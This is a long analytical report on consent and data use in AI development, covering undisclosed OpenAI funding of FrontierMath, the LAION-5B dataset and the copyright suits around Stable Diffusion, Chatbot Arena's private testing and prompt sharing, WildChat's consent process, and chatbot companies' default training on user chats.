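The contributors' main complaint was about consent. Critics argued that some of them would have turned the work down if they had known it was for OpenAI, or for any company building advanced AI. A mathematician who feared such systems might have been glad to write problems that would help warn the public how fast they were improving, but could have objected strongly to giving a leading developer a private copy to measure its progress against.

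People often work for less when they think the client is a charity, and Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists more than $4 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in April 2024 alone. A few hundred dollars for a problem that takes a specialist days to solve can seem low if the buyer is OpenAI. It is unknown how many contributors would have refused or asked for more on that basis.

Epoch AI defended itself by citing its contract, which required OpenAI's permission before any public mention of the company. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract explains why the paper did not mention OpenAI, but it is a weaker excuse for what Epoch AI told the contributors. Epoch AI acknowledged that the agreement did not stop it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. Knowing this would have let the most worried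 contributors decline or ask more questions. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without naming it. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) later stated plainly that it had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked.

The recruiters seem more likely to have left out the sponsor's name through carelessness than to deceive anyone, although a group that had negotiated a confidentiality clause must have known that the name mattered. The result for the contributors was the same either way. The Common Rule did not protect them because they were paid contractors, not research subjects. But withholding the name would be hard to justify under the Belmont Report's standard for incomplete disclosure, since knowing who was paying would not have made the contributors' math problems easier or harder.

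OpenAI bears some responsibility too. Epoch AI needed its permission, which OpenAI gave only when it had a result to announce.

### What changed afterwards

Epoch AI contacted the contributors individually to answer their questions. The clarification did not offer to withdraw anyone's problems, which by then belonged to OpenAI. For future work, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part. In June 2025 Epoch AI went further and undertook to keep ownership of any new benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access to them. It conceded that OpenAI's special position had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. (Unequal access to evaluation data also became an issue at Chatbot Arena.)

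The new policy on ownership did not apply to Tier 4 because OpenAI had already commissioned it. However, 20 of the Tier 4 problems stayed entirely with Epoch AI. The public page for the original benchmark, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, now states that OpenAI supports the project.

Other companies have had their models tested on different terms. When xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch AI signed no nondisclosure agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Google avoided seeing the problems in the test reported in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch AI's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into Google's system and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could not watch. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems.

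The newer FrontierMath benchmarks do more to fix the original problem. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, consists of questions that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch AI owns it outright. Anyone can buy the programs that check proposed answers, although OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A buyer can still use those programs to guide its research, but its rivals can now buy them too.

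Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems and testing code are all public. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Solutions will eventually enter training data, so Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected FrontierMath.

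## Stable Diffusion and the LAION image dataset

Stability AI, a London start-up, supported a non-profit whose dataset anyone could download, whereas OpenAI paid a non-profit for mathematics problems and kept most of them private. The dataset, LAION-5B, lists the web addresses and descriptions of 5.85 billion pictures. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures and was trained on material from LAION-5B. Most of the people who had made those pictures learned only afterwards, if at all, that their work had been used.

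### Who built what

LAION, an association based in Hamburg, collected the links and descriptions. A research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich developed the model together with Runway, a New York company that makes AI tools for images and film. Stability AI donated computing power for the training and sold access to the finished model through a website called DreamStudio.

The partners' roles overlapped. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, says in its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), filed in California, that Stability AI's launch announcement credited Runway and LAION as well as Stability AI's own AI team. EVOX also alleges that Stability AI and its then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, gave LAION money and computing resources in order to get pictures for training. LAION publicly thanked Stability AI as a sponsor when it announced the dataset,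 but the motive for the support is only an allegation.

### What the dataset contains

LAION-5B is a long table in which each row has the address of a picture, a description and some scores, but not the picture itself. LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took the addresses of pictures that came with a description. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, LAION downloaded the pictures in the second half of 2021, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and dropped the pairs that matched poorly. It kept only the addresses and descriptions of the rest.

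The software was CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, u and v. The more closely the two lists point in the same direction, the better the match:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28. A photograph of a red Volvo described as "red Volvo estate, front view" would probably pass, but the same photograph labelled "IMG_2041" probably would not. The filter tested whether the description was accurate, not who owned the picture or whether the people in it would object. LAION also estimated how likely a picture was to have a watermark, but left watermarked pictures in the dataset.

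Anyone who wanted to train on LAION-5B had to download the pictures again. To train Stable Diffusion, software added random noise to a compressed version of each picture, and the model used the picture's description to help estimate that noise. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty |ε − ε̂|², where ε is the noise and ε̂ is the model's estimate. The trained model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears.

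Mostaque reportedly boasted in 2022 that his company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This can't be literally true, because the English part of the dataset alone has about two billion pictures, which leaves about one byte for each. A single colour pixel normally takes three. But the model did memorise some pictures. EVOX Productions cites research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who got an early version of Stable Diffusion to produce near-identical copies of training images.

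The developers said openly that they had trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, but proving that the model learned from one particular picture is harder. If the picture's address is on LAION's list, the developers could have downloaded it, but links break, and the later stages of training used only selections from the dataset. According to the developers' published notes on the early versions, the last stages left out pictures with an estimated watermark probability of 50% or more. The first stage had no such filter, so EVOX's allegation that the companies chose not to use the watermark scores to avoid marked pictures is only partly right.

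### The charge of data laundering

In September 2022 the American technologist and blogger Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "data laundering". A university or non-profit gathers copyrighted material for research, where the law is more forgiving, and may also train a model on it. A company then builds a product on the result. Baio wrote that outsourcing this work "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2022). He thought it was unclear whether training on copyrighted pictures was legal, and that infringement would be harder to prove if the collecting and training had taken place in a non-commercial setting.

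Baio's second example was Make-A-Video, a model that Meta had just announced. Meta trained it partly on WebVid-10M, a set of about 10 million captioned clips that researchers at Oxford had collected from the stock-footage company Shutterstock. The researchers relied on a British copyright exception for non-commercial research. Meta could have afforded to license the clips. Stability AI had sponsored the dataset it used, but there is no public evidence that Meta commissioned or paid for WebVid, so Meta was using existing academic data.

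Face recognition had a similar history. The University of Washington published MegaFace, a collection of more than four million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and companies were among those that used it. IBM assembled about a million Flickr faces in 2019. Many of the photographers had chosen licences that let others reuse their pictures, so copyright was less of an obstacle, but the people in the photographs had usually agreed to nothing. (The face recognition models that an American regulator later ordered a company to delete came from photos uploaded by its own app's users.)

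Unlike people who launder money, LAION and Stability AI hid little. LAION named its sponsors, Stability AI named LAION as the source of its training data, and anyone could search the list of pictures. Outsiders who searched it found serious problems. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took it offline and later released a cleaned version. The writers in Google's Wordcraft workshop had no comparable way to search LaMDA's training text.

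This openness is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but Baio's main complaint was about liability. Naming a sponsor does not make it answerable for how a dataset was built. A public list also gives photographers no choice about the use of their images if they discover it only after the model's release. By then nobody could recall every copy of Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI had released it for anyone to download.

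### The European exceptions for text and data mining

European copyright law gives research more freedom, as Baio supposed, but it also gives companies some freedom. A 2019 EU directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse works for information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries and museums. For scientific research, they may copy works they can lawfully access, and copyright holders cannot opt out, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) explains. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, and applies to any purpose, but copyright holders can opt out by reserving their rights. For works online, German law recognises a reservation only if it is machine-readable. A common method is a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to the programs that crawl websites.

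A non-profit can lose the benefit of Article 3 through its ties to a company, but only if the company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. If the non-profit releases its dataset to everyone at the same time, nobody has preferential access. It can therefore accept a company's money and still qualify, even if that company profits most.

However, the research exception that covers LAION does not cover its users. A company that downloads the pictures to train a product makes its own copies, and within the EU it would normally have to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs. Baio's worry is stronger when a university also trains the model, because a company can then use the finished model without copying any pictures.

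### Kneschke v LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke took LAION to court over these exceptions. In April 2023 he found "heaps" of his stock photographs in one of its datasets, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them, and LAION replied that it held only links. Kneschke then sued over a copy LAION had made in 2021, when it downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to compare the image with its description. He sought an injunction against such copying.

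The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit on 27 September 2024 (LG Hamburg, 2024). LAION had held its founding meeting in July 2021, shortly before the downloads, and the two sides disagreed about its real purpose. The court accepted that LAION had acted for scientific research. According to Wolters Kluwer's *German Regional Court Landgericht of Hamburg paves the way*, the judges counted preparatory work as research if it aimed at gaining knowledge later. They decided whether the purpose was commercial based on the activity itself, not the institution's funding.

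Kneschke also argued that companies backed LAION. One of its founding members had gone to work for Stability AI, and a private company had allegedly financed the dataset. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* reports that neither point persuaded the court that a company had the kind of influence over LAION that would rule out the exception. The court's finding was limited to the evidence Kneschke could produce, and an outsider suing a non-profit has little way of knowing what it agreed with its sponsors in private.

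Hamburg's higher court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. The court explained in its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), that LAION could also rely on the general exception, a question the first court had left open. The picture agency's website had banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", and the judges treated that ban as Kneschke's own. But they found he had not shown that a ban in ordinary prose was machine-readable in the second half of 2021. Software now understands such prose much better, so the same words might count for more against a copy made today.

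The appeal court also upheld the research exception. In its view, building the dataset was a methodical and verifiable process aimed at later knowledge, and so was applied research. It did not matter that commercial developers could use the data, because no private company had decisive influence over LAION. This is a generous reading, under which almost any careful non-profit that builds datasets could call itself a research organisation. (The definition of research that the European Commission has proposed for the GDPR is a separate matter.)

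Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a further appeal on 3 September 2026, and Deutschlandfunk's *Urheberrecht* (2026) previewed the case that day. Less than a week later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were poised to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, with questions about machine-readable opt-outs and research exemptions. The German judges are due to announce their decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would delay the outcome, but the EU court's answers would apply throughout the EU.

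Even a complete victory for LAION would not settle whether companies may train on the pictures. Pesch (2025), in *The case of LAION*, notes that the first judgment concerned only the preparation of datasets, and Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) describes the appeal similarly. A Munich court has since treated dataset preparation and training differently, in a suit over song lyrics that the German royalty collector GEMA brought against OpenAI. According to the summary in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), the general exception covers copying to build training data but not copying during training. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the court saw no analytical purpose in lyrics that remained stored in the model. That case is also under appeal.

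Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, seems more willing to allow training. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reports that in his view training mostly remains lawful, although Google Gemini's answers may infringe press publishers' rights. The court is free to disagree with him.

### The car photographs at Stanford

American copyright law has no equivalent of Articles 3 and 4. Universities and companies both rely on fair use, a flexible defence. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. EVOX has sued both a university that published a dataset and companies that it says exploited LAION's dataset.

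In the university case, EVOX Productions' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Stanford researchers gathered pictures from commercial sites such as cars.com, used them to develop a computer program and then put the pictures themselves online. LAION, by contrast, published only links. One Stanford dataset included 11,364 of EVOX's photographs, and another, Stanford Cars, included 225. Other websites copied Stanford Cars. The version on the hosting site Hugging Face contains 8,144 pictures, and EVOX believes that users have downloaded it at least 90,000 times.

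EVOX acknowledges that Stanford shared the data so that other researchers could check its results, but objects that Stanford had no way of knowing whether the people downloading the pictures were academics. Sighthound, a company that sells software for reading licence plates, stated that it had fine-tuned a model on Stanford Cars. EVOX does not allege that any company commissioned or paid for the dataset, which makes the case more like WebVid than LAION.

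*Stanford University sued for copyright infringement* (2026), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that EVOX first sued on 31 December 2024. The suit originally named three other institutions, but only Stanford remains. BYU Copyright Blog's *The Race Isn't Over* reports that in July 2025 the judge let the direct infringement claim against Stanford go ahead. She dismissed the claim that Stanford was responsible for other people's infringement, but allowed EVOX to rewrite it.

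Stanford answered the amended complaint in March 2026, arguing that it had made the images available for academic research and that this was fair use. The judge could decide the case without a trial in a stage that begins in December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally?* (2026). The blog calls the disputed dataset ImageNet, a collection of nearly 14 million images, but the complaint names Stanford Cars, though the web address for one set of photographs includes "imagenet".

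### Who answers for the training

EVOX sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and the online art community DeviantArt in July 2026. EVOX had found 103,957 links in the English part of LAION-5B to copies of its photographs, all hosted on other companies' websites. It had instructed crawlers to stay off its stock-photo website since 2012, but that instruction did not cover copies on its customers' sites. Kneschke had a similar problem because his opt-out depended on the wording of a picture agency's terms.

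EVOX Productions also quotes LAION's warning that the dataset "should only be used for academic research purposes". LAION did not own the pictures and could not license them, so the warning is more useful to EVOX as evidence of what the companies knew than as a rule they broke.

Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the case on 12 October 2026. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that Stability AI considers the training fair use and argues that EVOX sued too late, because the model and the datasets had been public since October 2022, more than three years before it sued. EVOX states in its complaint that it could not reasonably have discovered the copying before July 2023. If the court accepts Stability AI's argument, making the dataset public will have hurt the photographers, because they would have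 been expected to search billions of links for their own work.

Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model. If they are right, and German courts continue to protect LAION, responsibility for training will fall mainly on Stability AI. Baio's fear that nobody would be accountable would then be exaggerated, but a photographer would still have to work out which organisation made each copy, and in which country. The California court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027.

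## Chatbot Arena, a university project that collects prompts and votes

Chatbot Arena is a website for comparing AI models. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The votes go into a public ranking that AI companies often quote when they launch a model. Unlike the photographers whose work is in LAION's dataset, who never chose to contribute, Arena's visitors type their prompts themselves, under terms that allow AI developers to use them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It now belongs to a company called Arena, which investors valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

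### How votes become ratings

The models' names appear only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway it. Visitors can also choose two named models or chat with just one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, these chats don't affect the ranking but the company still collects the prompts for research.

To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model i a strength π, and the probability that model i beats model j is

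P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Suppose model B wins 75 of 100 votes against model C, and model A wins 60 of 100 against B, with no ties. If C's strength is 1, B's must be 3, because 3/(3 + 1) is 75%. A's must be 4.5, because 4.5/(4.5 + 3) is 60%. A should then beat C about 82% of the time (4.5/5.5), although nobody has compared the two. The published ratings use a scale like that of chess, on which a model ten times as strong as another scores 400 points more. If C has 1,000 points, B has about 1,191 and A about 1,261. Real votes are never this consistent, so the software calculates the strengths that make all the votes, taken together, most probable.

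Reward models use the same formula, with d as the difference between the logarithms of two strengths. Arena's votes are preference data, so a developer that has them along with the prompts and answers could use them for training as well as ranking.

### From Berkeley to a $3.1 billion company

The research group LMSYS and a Berkeley laboratory opened the site in May 2023. Within a year it had collected over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models. LMSYS (2024) said the project relied entirely on donations of money, cloud credits and free access to models, with "no strings attached".

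The organisers turned the project into a company, LMArena, in April 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. One of the two lead investors in the January round was the investment arm of the University of California, the university system where the project began. Later that month the company shortened its name to Arena. In October it raised another $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

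LMArena's money comes from AI Evaluations, a service it began selling to businesses and AI developers in September 2025. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Visitors still use the site for free.

When it raised its first money, LMArena promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". The company now sells to the firms it ranks, though no public evidence shows that a customer can buy a better rating. People who voted in 2023 helped a research project that depended on donations, and their votes built much of the reputation that the company sells. European visitors may have a legal argument here, because European regulators' draft guidelines call for a compatibility test when an organisation moves personal data from research into a product.

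### What visitors are told and what developers get

Anyone who browses the site accepts Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, last updated in February 2026. Visitors keep ownership of their prompts but grant Arena a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use them and earn money from them. Arena and the companies behind the models may use the material "to develop, enhance, evolve and improve the Service and any related technology". Visitors acknowledge that they have "no expectation of privacy" in what they send.

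Arena's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to give developers people's chats, votes and other personal information "for their use in evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". This clause does not use the word "training", but it is broad enough to cover it. Arena's *How It Works* states more plainly that visitors' feedback "directly influences how new AI models are developed".

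The company's statements about privacy don't quite agree. In its FAQ, Arena promises to de-identify anything it shares with the public or with a developer working to improve AI, but its privacy policy lets it share personal information with both. In an earlier version of the FAQ, LMArena told visitors, "We never share any personal information, just the conversation and votes." But a conversation can be personal information. If Claire had used Arena to write her letter to the landlord, two companies might have received her address and her son's diagnosis at once. She would also have broken the terms, which forbid visitors to enter medical and other personal details.

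The privacy policy gives all users choices about matters such as marketing emails and cookies, but no option to use the site without sharing their chats with developers. In Europe, Arena's legal basis for research and for improving its service is mainly legitimate interest, so Europeans can object to these uses.

The data a developer receives depends on its relationship with Arena. A company that runs its own model gets every prompt Arena sends to that model. In 2024, LMSYS separately offered developers testing an unreleased model up to 20% of the votes on it, and promised to publish the same data later. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy, still provides for giving these developers conversation data "to help them improve their models", but without the 20% limit or the promise to publish. Customers of AI Evaluations get what LMArena calls "representative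 samples of feedback data".

Everyone else can use only the public releases. The best known is LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the Berkeley group published in 2023 and which contains one million conversations with 25 models. LMArena had released 1.5 million prompts in total by the site's second anniversary (LMArena, 2025).

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Thirteen researchers argued in April 2025 that this arrangement favoured a few large companies. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and they acknowledged that its models were in the ranking. They had become suspicious when one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals, and the organisers told them that some companies were testing several versions of a model in private.

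*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records were public, but they did not include private tests. To find private tests, the researchers collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had developed them. Models sometimes answer this question wrongly, so the counts of private tests are approximate.

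The team attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. The team found no private tests by academic laboratories. A company could test many versions, publish the best score and withdraw the others. The published score would then partly reflect luck, as it does when a company picks its best FrontierMath score.

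Private versions also bring in data. When Cohere went from one test version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also decided how often each model appeared. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had received an estimated 62.8%, which was 68 times the share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined. These estimates of access are based on how many comparisons each company's models took part in, and they don't show what any company did with the prompts.

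To test how useful the data could be, the team fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then gave each copy the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a test made from difficult Arena prompts, and had GPT-4o judge its answers against those of a similar-sized Llama model.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
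|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the general knowledge score fell slightly. The model had apparently become better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, without becoming more knowledgeable. Visitors also repeat their own and each other's prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company with one month's prompts has already seen part of the next month's test.

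Singh and colleagues thought it likely that companies were exploiting their Arena data, because a high ranking was so valuable. The suspicion is reasonable, but the only training on Arena data that Singh and colleagues demonstrated was training they did themselves. They also pointed out that a company can benefit without training on the prompts directly, for example by using them to decide how much weight to give each source of training data or to generate similar examples.

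### The organisers' reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisers objected that the first version of the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ largely because the paper counted only fully open-source models and left out those, such as Llama, whose developers publish the finished model but not everything needed to rebuild it. The revised paper gives 8.9% for the first group and 29.7% for the second, which together come close to the organisers' figure.

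The organisers also rejected the estimate of how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues had simulated the effect and reported a gain of roughly 100 points from testing 10 versions (elsewhere in the paper, the gain is about 50 points from 20). The organisers replied that the result depended entirely on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. Their own simulation, based on real Arena votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and they said even that would gradually disappear as new votes came in.

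The organisers are probably right about pure luck. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would on average be rated about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues had entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The organisers correctly noted that the margins of error overlapped.

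But companies rarely test identical copies. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Their margins also overlap slightly, but some of the gap may be real. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers argued that part of a benchmark's job is to help a developer find its best version. This is a good defence if the developer then releases the version that did well, but Meta did not release the version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had entered. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", said Meta should have made this clearer, and promised to tighten their rules.

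LMArena denied favouring big companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine that year. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, as it pointed out, but the policy did not mention that a developer could test several versions at once, and a small laboratory could easily have missed the opportunity. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often because visitors preferred them. That may well be good for visitors, but it still gives the leading companies more data.

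Their last objection was that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, so it did not show that anyone could gain as much on the live site. Singh and colleagues had named ArenaHard in their summary and argued that its rankings closely match Arena's, but that match might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment makes an advantage on the live ranking plausible, but it did not measure one.

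People disagree about whether the advantage is a bad thing. LMArena argued that when testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing!" Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, proposed releasing all the data so that every developer would have the same opportunity. The organisers had earlier said they held most of it back because developers might tune their models to the test. Full release would make the competition fairer, but it would also make everything visitors had typed public.

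### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on how many versions a developer can test privately, perhaps three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither. Its current policy openly allows developers to test several versions, sets no maximum, and lets them withdraw an unreleased model before its rating stabilizes.

If a model was first tested in private, Arena now also marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. It keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had all but disappeared from the comparisons without any announcement, while the official list of retired models had only 47 entries. At least one model in every comparison must now be publicly available. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that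 the two versions are identical, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current text omits that example but lets Arena adjust exposure for "overall user experience".

These changes mostly concern fairness between developers. Visitors have gained little control over where their prompts go.

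### WildChat and explicit consent

In April 2023, just before Chatbot Arena opened, another group of researchers began offering free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. They ran two chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, and users didn't need an account. One of the researchers, Yuntian Deng, later co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

*WildChat* (2024) says that each user first saw an agreement titled "User Consent for Data Collection, Use, and Sharing". *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the researchers asked for consent twice. Arena treats browsing as acceptance, whereas WildChat users had to agree before chatting and could tell from the title alone that the agreement covered sharing. The WildChat dataset was also open to everyone, so no company could see more of it by entering more models.

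The first full release ran to May 2024 and contained 1,039,785 conversations, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A later edition, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, irregular spikes in activity near its end, and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid what seemed to be mostly automated traffic.

Even this consent had weaknesses. Free access to GPT-4 was attractive when OpenAI charged for it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people with few alternatives are less free to refuse. The licence also lets anyone reuse the conversations if they credit the source, so a user who agreed to help research may have helped a company build a product. In this case, researchers at least are known to have trained models on the data.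 *WildFeedback* (2024) used the complaints and praise in WildChat to adapt language models to users' preferences.

To protect users, the researchers ran software to remove names and other identifying details. They also recorded the country and state for each internet address, then replaced the address with a scrambled code. However, *WildFeedback* warns that these codes, together with browser details, could let someone link conversations by the same user. A few chats that are harmless on their own might identify a person when read together.

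The text itself was a bigger problem. *Trust No Bot* (2024) studied a sample of WildChat and found "deeply personal self-disclosures". It concluded that existing tools for detecting personal details were too limited, and that developers also needed ways to recognise sensitive topics. A message about an illness or an affair may also concern somebody else, and a user who agrees to publication can't agree on that person's behalf.

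*Trust No Bot* disclosed its findings to the WildChat team before publication, and the team later removed more personal information. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that the team has also removed some users from the dataset at their request. The planned release of that study's own data will require other researchers to fetch the conversations from the official WildChat dataset, so chats the team has deleted there will be missing from the study's data too.

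## Training on conversations with consumer chatbots

WildChat's users had to agree to a consent form before they could type anything. Most big commercial chatbots instead have a setting that allows training on conversations. It is usually on by default, so users who never open the settings menu allow training without having chosen to.

### What six companies' policies permit

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates these companies have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. In May 2025 the Stanford researchers collected each company's main privacy policy and any linked documents that covered the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service and collected the documents linked at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings, which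 brought the total to 28. The OpenAI documents were its main policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions.

The team then labeled passages in the documents by hand so that it could compare the companies point by point. Most of the labels came from California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies must follow, and some came from the GDPR. The researchers created others for practices that neither law mentions, such as using chats as training data. A second person checked each labeler's work. The team chose not to use language models because of the risk of errors.

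King and colleagues conclude that companies that write that they "may" train on chats are doing so unless they rule it out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it isn't proof. There is better evidence for OpenAI, which writes on its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out.

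King and colleagues' main finding is that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company might review and keep conversations to improve its AI models, and their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". They are also inconsistent about Google, writing in one passage that it offers no clear way to opt out but listing one in the table. They admit that they found it hard to search so many documents for answers to their questions, and they suspect that consumers would find it practically impossible.

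Every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI set the loosest limits. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, which users could change to three or 36 months. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, detached from the user's account.

Companies with other popular products could also train on data from those products. Microsoft stated that it used data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages, and its use of Europeans' public posts became a separate dispute. Purpose limitation is supposed to restrain this kind of reuse, in which data from a Bing search for a plumber, for example, helps improve a chatbot. Microsoft was the only company to describe removing particular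 details, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, from chats before training, and it excluded the contents of uploaded files.

### Children's chats

The companies differed most over children. Anthropic accepted no users under 18, but did not check ages before opening an account. Microsoft accepted teenagers and promised not to train on the chats of those who had signed in. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. King and colleagues found no separate rule at Amazon, Meta or OpenAI, and inferred that these companies probably treated teenagers' chats like everyone else's. That inference is reasonable for Meta and OpenAI but shaky for Amazon, because they write that it allowed 13-year-olds to open accounts but record the opposite in their table.

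OpenAI now lets parents decide whether it may train on their teenager's conversations, but only if their accounts are linked. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports that plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California accuse the company of taking sensitive information from millions of young users without valid consent and training its models on it.

European countries let teenagers consent to online services starting at an age between 13 and 16, depending on the country, so King and colleagues' claim that children cannot legally consent to training is too broad. But when training is on by default, companies don't ask users for consent first, and a 13-year-old is less likely than an adult to look for the setting that turns it off.

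### Settings compared

The table below gives each company's latest position documented here. Only OpenAI's row is fully current. The positions from 2025 may have changed since, because companies often revise these settings.

| Developer | Default for consumer chats | Retention | Human review | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (December 2026) | Training on, with an opt-out | Chats that users delete go within 30 days, with exceptions | Yes; opting out stops review for training, but not for abuse, support or legal matters | Excluded unless the organisation opts in |
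| Anthropic (autumn 2025) | Training switch preset to on | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Confirmed in September 2026 for users with training on | Excluded |
| Google (May 2025) | Training on, with an opt-out | 18 months by default; three years for reviewed chats | Yes, and still disclosed in Gemini in September 2026 | Excluded in Google Workspace |
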